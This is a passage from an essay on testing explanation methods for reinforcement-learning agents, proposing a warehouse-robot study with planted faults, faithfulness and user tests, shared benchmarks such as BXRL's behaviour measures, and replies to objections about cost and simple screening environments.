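A study could define success as choosing correctly whether to stop a robot or let it continue. Participants would watch each run until it paused ten seconds before its outcome, then make that choice. Half the runs would end in an accident if the robot continued.

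score = % of accidents stopped − % of safe runs stopped

Someone who always stops the robot scores 0, and so does someone who never stops it. The company decides in advance that the tree has to raise the average score by at least 10 points compared with a plain video.

**2. Build the environments.** The team picks four properties that might matter: floor size (small or large), inputs (named measurements or camera images), view (the whole floor or only what is ahead) and traffic (none or forklifts). These give 16 combinations, and the team generates one random simulated warehouse for each.

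**3. The team trains eight robots for each warehouse.** Two are healthy, and the other six are split evenly among three planted faults. The faults are the reliance on yellow tape, a position sensor that is off by half a metre, and a penalty of 2 points for falling instead of 20. On the original grid, the smaller penalty would raise the value of the risky short route to 0.9 × 10 − 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.8, above the 5 points for the safe one. The team trains 128 robots in all and confirms that each fault changes behaviour.

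**4. Faithfulness test.** The team fits a decision tree with at most 20 branches to each robot. It then changes one fact at a time in 50 situations per robot, for example by removing the tape from a staircase, and checks whether the tree and the robot still choose the same move. The team keeps warehouses where the trees fail in the study, because dropping them would inflate the later results.

**5. Usefulness to volunteers.** The team randomly assigns 240 people to three equal groups. One group sees only the current run, another sees the run with a plain video of the robot's earlier behaviour, and the third sees the run with its tree. Each person judges eight runs in each of four warehouses.

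**6. The analysis should treat the warehouses as a sample.** Suppose the tree group scores 15 points higher than the video group on average. If the true gain varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% range for a new warehouse is about 2 to 28 points. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the range is about −12 to 42, so the company can't promise that the trees will help in the next warehouse.

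Accurate predictions about new cases would support a wider claim. A different team could build simulations of four real warehouses. The first team would publish its predicted gain for each, then run the test with 60 new volunteers.

**8. Repeating the key test with supervisors.** Thirty-six supervisors from three warehouses would each watch a real robot make 20 runs, ten with the tree and ten with a plain video, in varying order. They would have ten seconds to decide whether to stop it. An automatic brake would halt the robot at the top of the stairs to keep it from falling. At two minutes per run, the test would take 24 hours of robot time, and the result would still be uncertain by up to about 15 points either way. Because faults are much more common in this test than in normal work, the company should afterwards count accidents and needless stops over several months of routine use.

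The team should write down in advance what each possible result would do to the claim:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The trees match the robots until someone removes the tape | The trees are not faithful, even if they help people in taped buildings |
| The tree does better than no explanation but no better than the video | The claim fails, because watching the robot works as well |
| The tree group stops more accidents but also as many more safe runs | The claim fails, because the tree only makes people more cautious |
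| The gain is 25 points with named inputs and 5 with camera images | The claim narrows to named inputs and needs a test in new warehouses |
| The tree helps with the tape fault but not with the sensor fault | The claim narrows to one kind of fault |
| The predictions for the four new warehouses are wrong | The team doesn't know where the method works |
| Volunteers benefit but supervisors don't | The claim fails for supervisors, though the tree may help people with more time |

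If the standard deviation were 12 points, the difference between named inputs and camera images in the fourth row would alone account for more than two-thirds of the variation. Deliberately varying the properties therefore lets the team give a usable rule for where to expect success, instead of only warning that results differ.

### What shared standards can add

Methods would be easier to compare if researchers tested them in the same environments, with the same faults and measures. *XRL-Bench* already makes this possible for several measures of fidelity. Gyevnar and Towers suggest a public competition to draw researchers towards more complex environments. The objective measures that Gyevnar and Towers compare would also help, because two studies can only be combined if their participants do comparable tasks.

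A shared benchmark could show which explanation method works best for each type of fault, instead of producing a single ranking. Rachum and colleagues predict that different methods will help with different faults. They plan to run every combination of method and fault at least six times and put the average repair scores in a grid. They will then repeatedly shuffle the method labels within each fault. If the real grid shows a stronger pattern than almost all the shuffled ones, a developer should choose a method by the type of fault.

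Popular benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because developers tune their methods to them and a language model that repairs agents may have memorized common faults during training. Rachum and colleagues therefore plan to hold back some new combinations of faults.

Another obstacle to comparison is that researchers often use the same word for different behaviours. In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy:

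*m*: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A higher number means the agent shows the behaviour more strongly. This measure is intended for patterns that recur across many episodes and occur in particular situations. One example given is a group of warehouse robots that "play chicken", driving at each other and swerving at the last moment. Three such robots collided in 2021 and started a large fire. Explaining one swerve might reveal only the details of that incident, while explaining the entire policy would include a lot of irrelevant detail about stacking boxes.

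Some measures compare two situations. For the robot that relies on tape, a researcher could use:

*m*(π) = π(right | stairs without tape) − π(right | stairs with tape)

If the robot goes right with probability 0.9 when the tape is missing and 0.1 when it is there, the measure is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the robot responds to the stairs themselves, it goes right with probability 0.1 in both cases, and the measure is 0. This measure lets two explanation methods address the same question. A researcher can also test an explanation that attributes the behavior to training by removing half the tape, retraining the robot and checking whether the measure falls.

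The result depends on the chosen situations. In an example from Rachum and colleagues, a measure based on cars 20 metres behind another vehicle would give a low score to an agent that always overtakes at 10 metres. Some policies may also never meet the chosen situations, and their responses there could be meaningless. The definition is also harder to share between environments, since a measure based on one robot's camera images can't be applied directly to a robot with different sensors.

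*BXRL* provides a precise way to state what needs explaining, but there is no evidence in it yet that any method explains it. Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing methods and provide a motorway simulator for testing them, but leave it to others to implement the adaptations.

### Objections

Such studies can be expensive, though parts of them are cheap. Towers and colleagues paid their participants £500 in total, before fees, for a survey that typically took 14 minutes. At £10 each for half an hour, the 300 volunteers in the warehouse example would cost £3,000. Training 128 robots could cost far more, especially those with cameras, and so could time in real warehouses. A team with less money can test fewer properties and use language models for early rounds. Rachum and colleagues propose checking their language model's results against interviews with about 12 people who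 have software experience. A team that can't afford even this can still publish its results and limit its claim to the game it tested.

Results from one warehouse may be evidence about another, despite the objection that every deployment is unique. Warehouses differ in many ways, but most of the differences, such as the colour of the shelves, may not affect whether a tree helps a supervisor. Researchers can find out which differences matter by varying them one at a time. If a warehouse is unlike all others in the ways that matter, its owner needs a local test and should give the supplier's demonstrations elsewhere as little weight as the researchers' studies. Warehouses also change over time, so the owner has to decide which changes require a new test.

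The strongest objection is that simple environments are good enough for early screening. Gyevnar and Towers also regard them as a necessary first step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has 20 methods, of which 5 would work in the warehouse. In a test on a grid, 4 of those 5 pass, and so do 5 of the other 15. The developer now has 9 methods to test in the warehouse instead of 20, and has lost only one that would work. This is a sensible use of a grid, but a method that passes still has only a 4 in 9 chance of working in the warehouse.

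The screen also has to resemble the final task in relevant ways. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed good evidence when tested alone often failed to help an investigator. The investigator might rarely use them, miss the evidence among irrelevant output, or fail to draw the right conclusion from it. Screening can also reject good methods, as it would have rejected feature visualisation in CoinRun. Before discarding a method that fails on a grid, a developer should check whether the cause of the failure would also be present in the warehouse.
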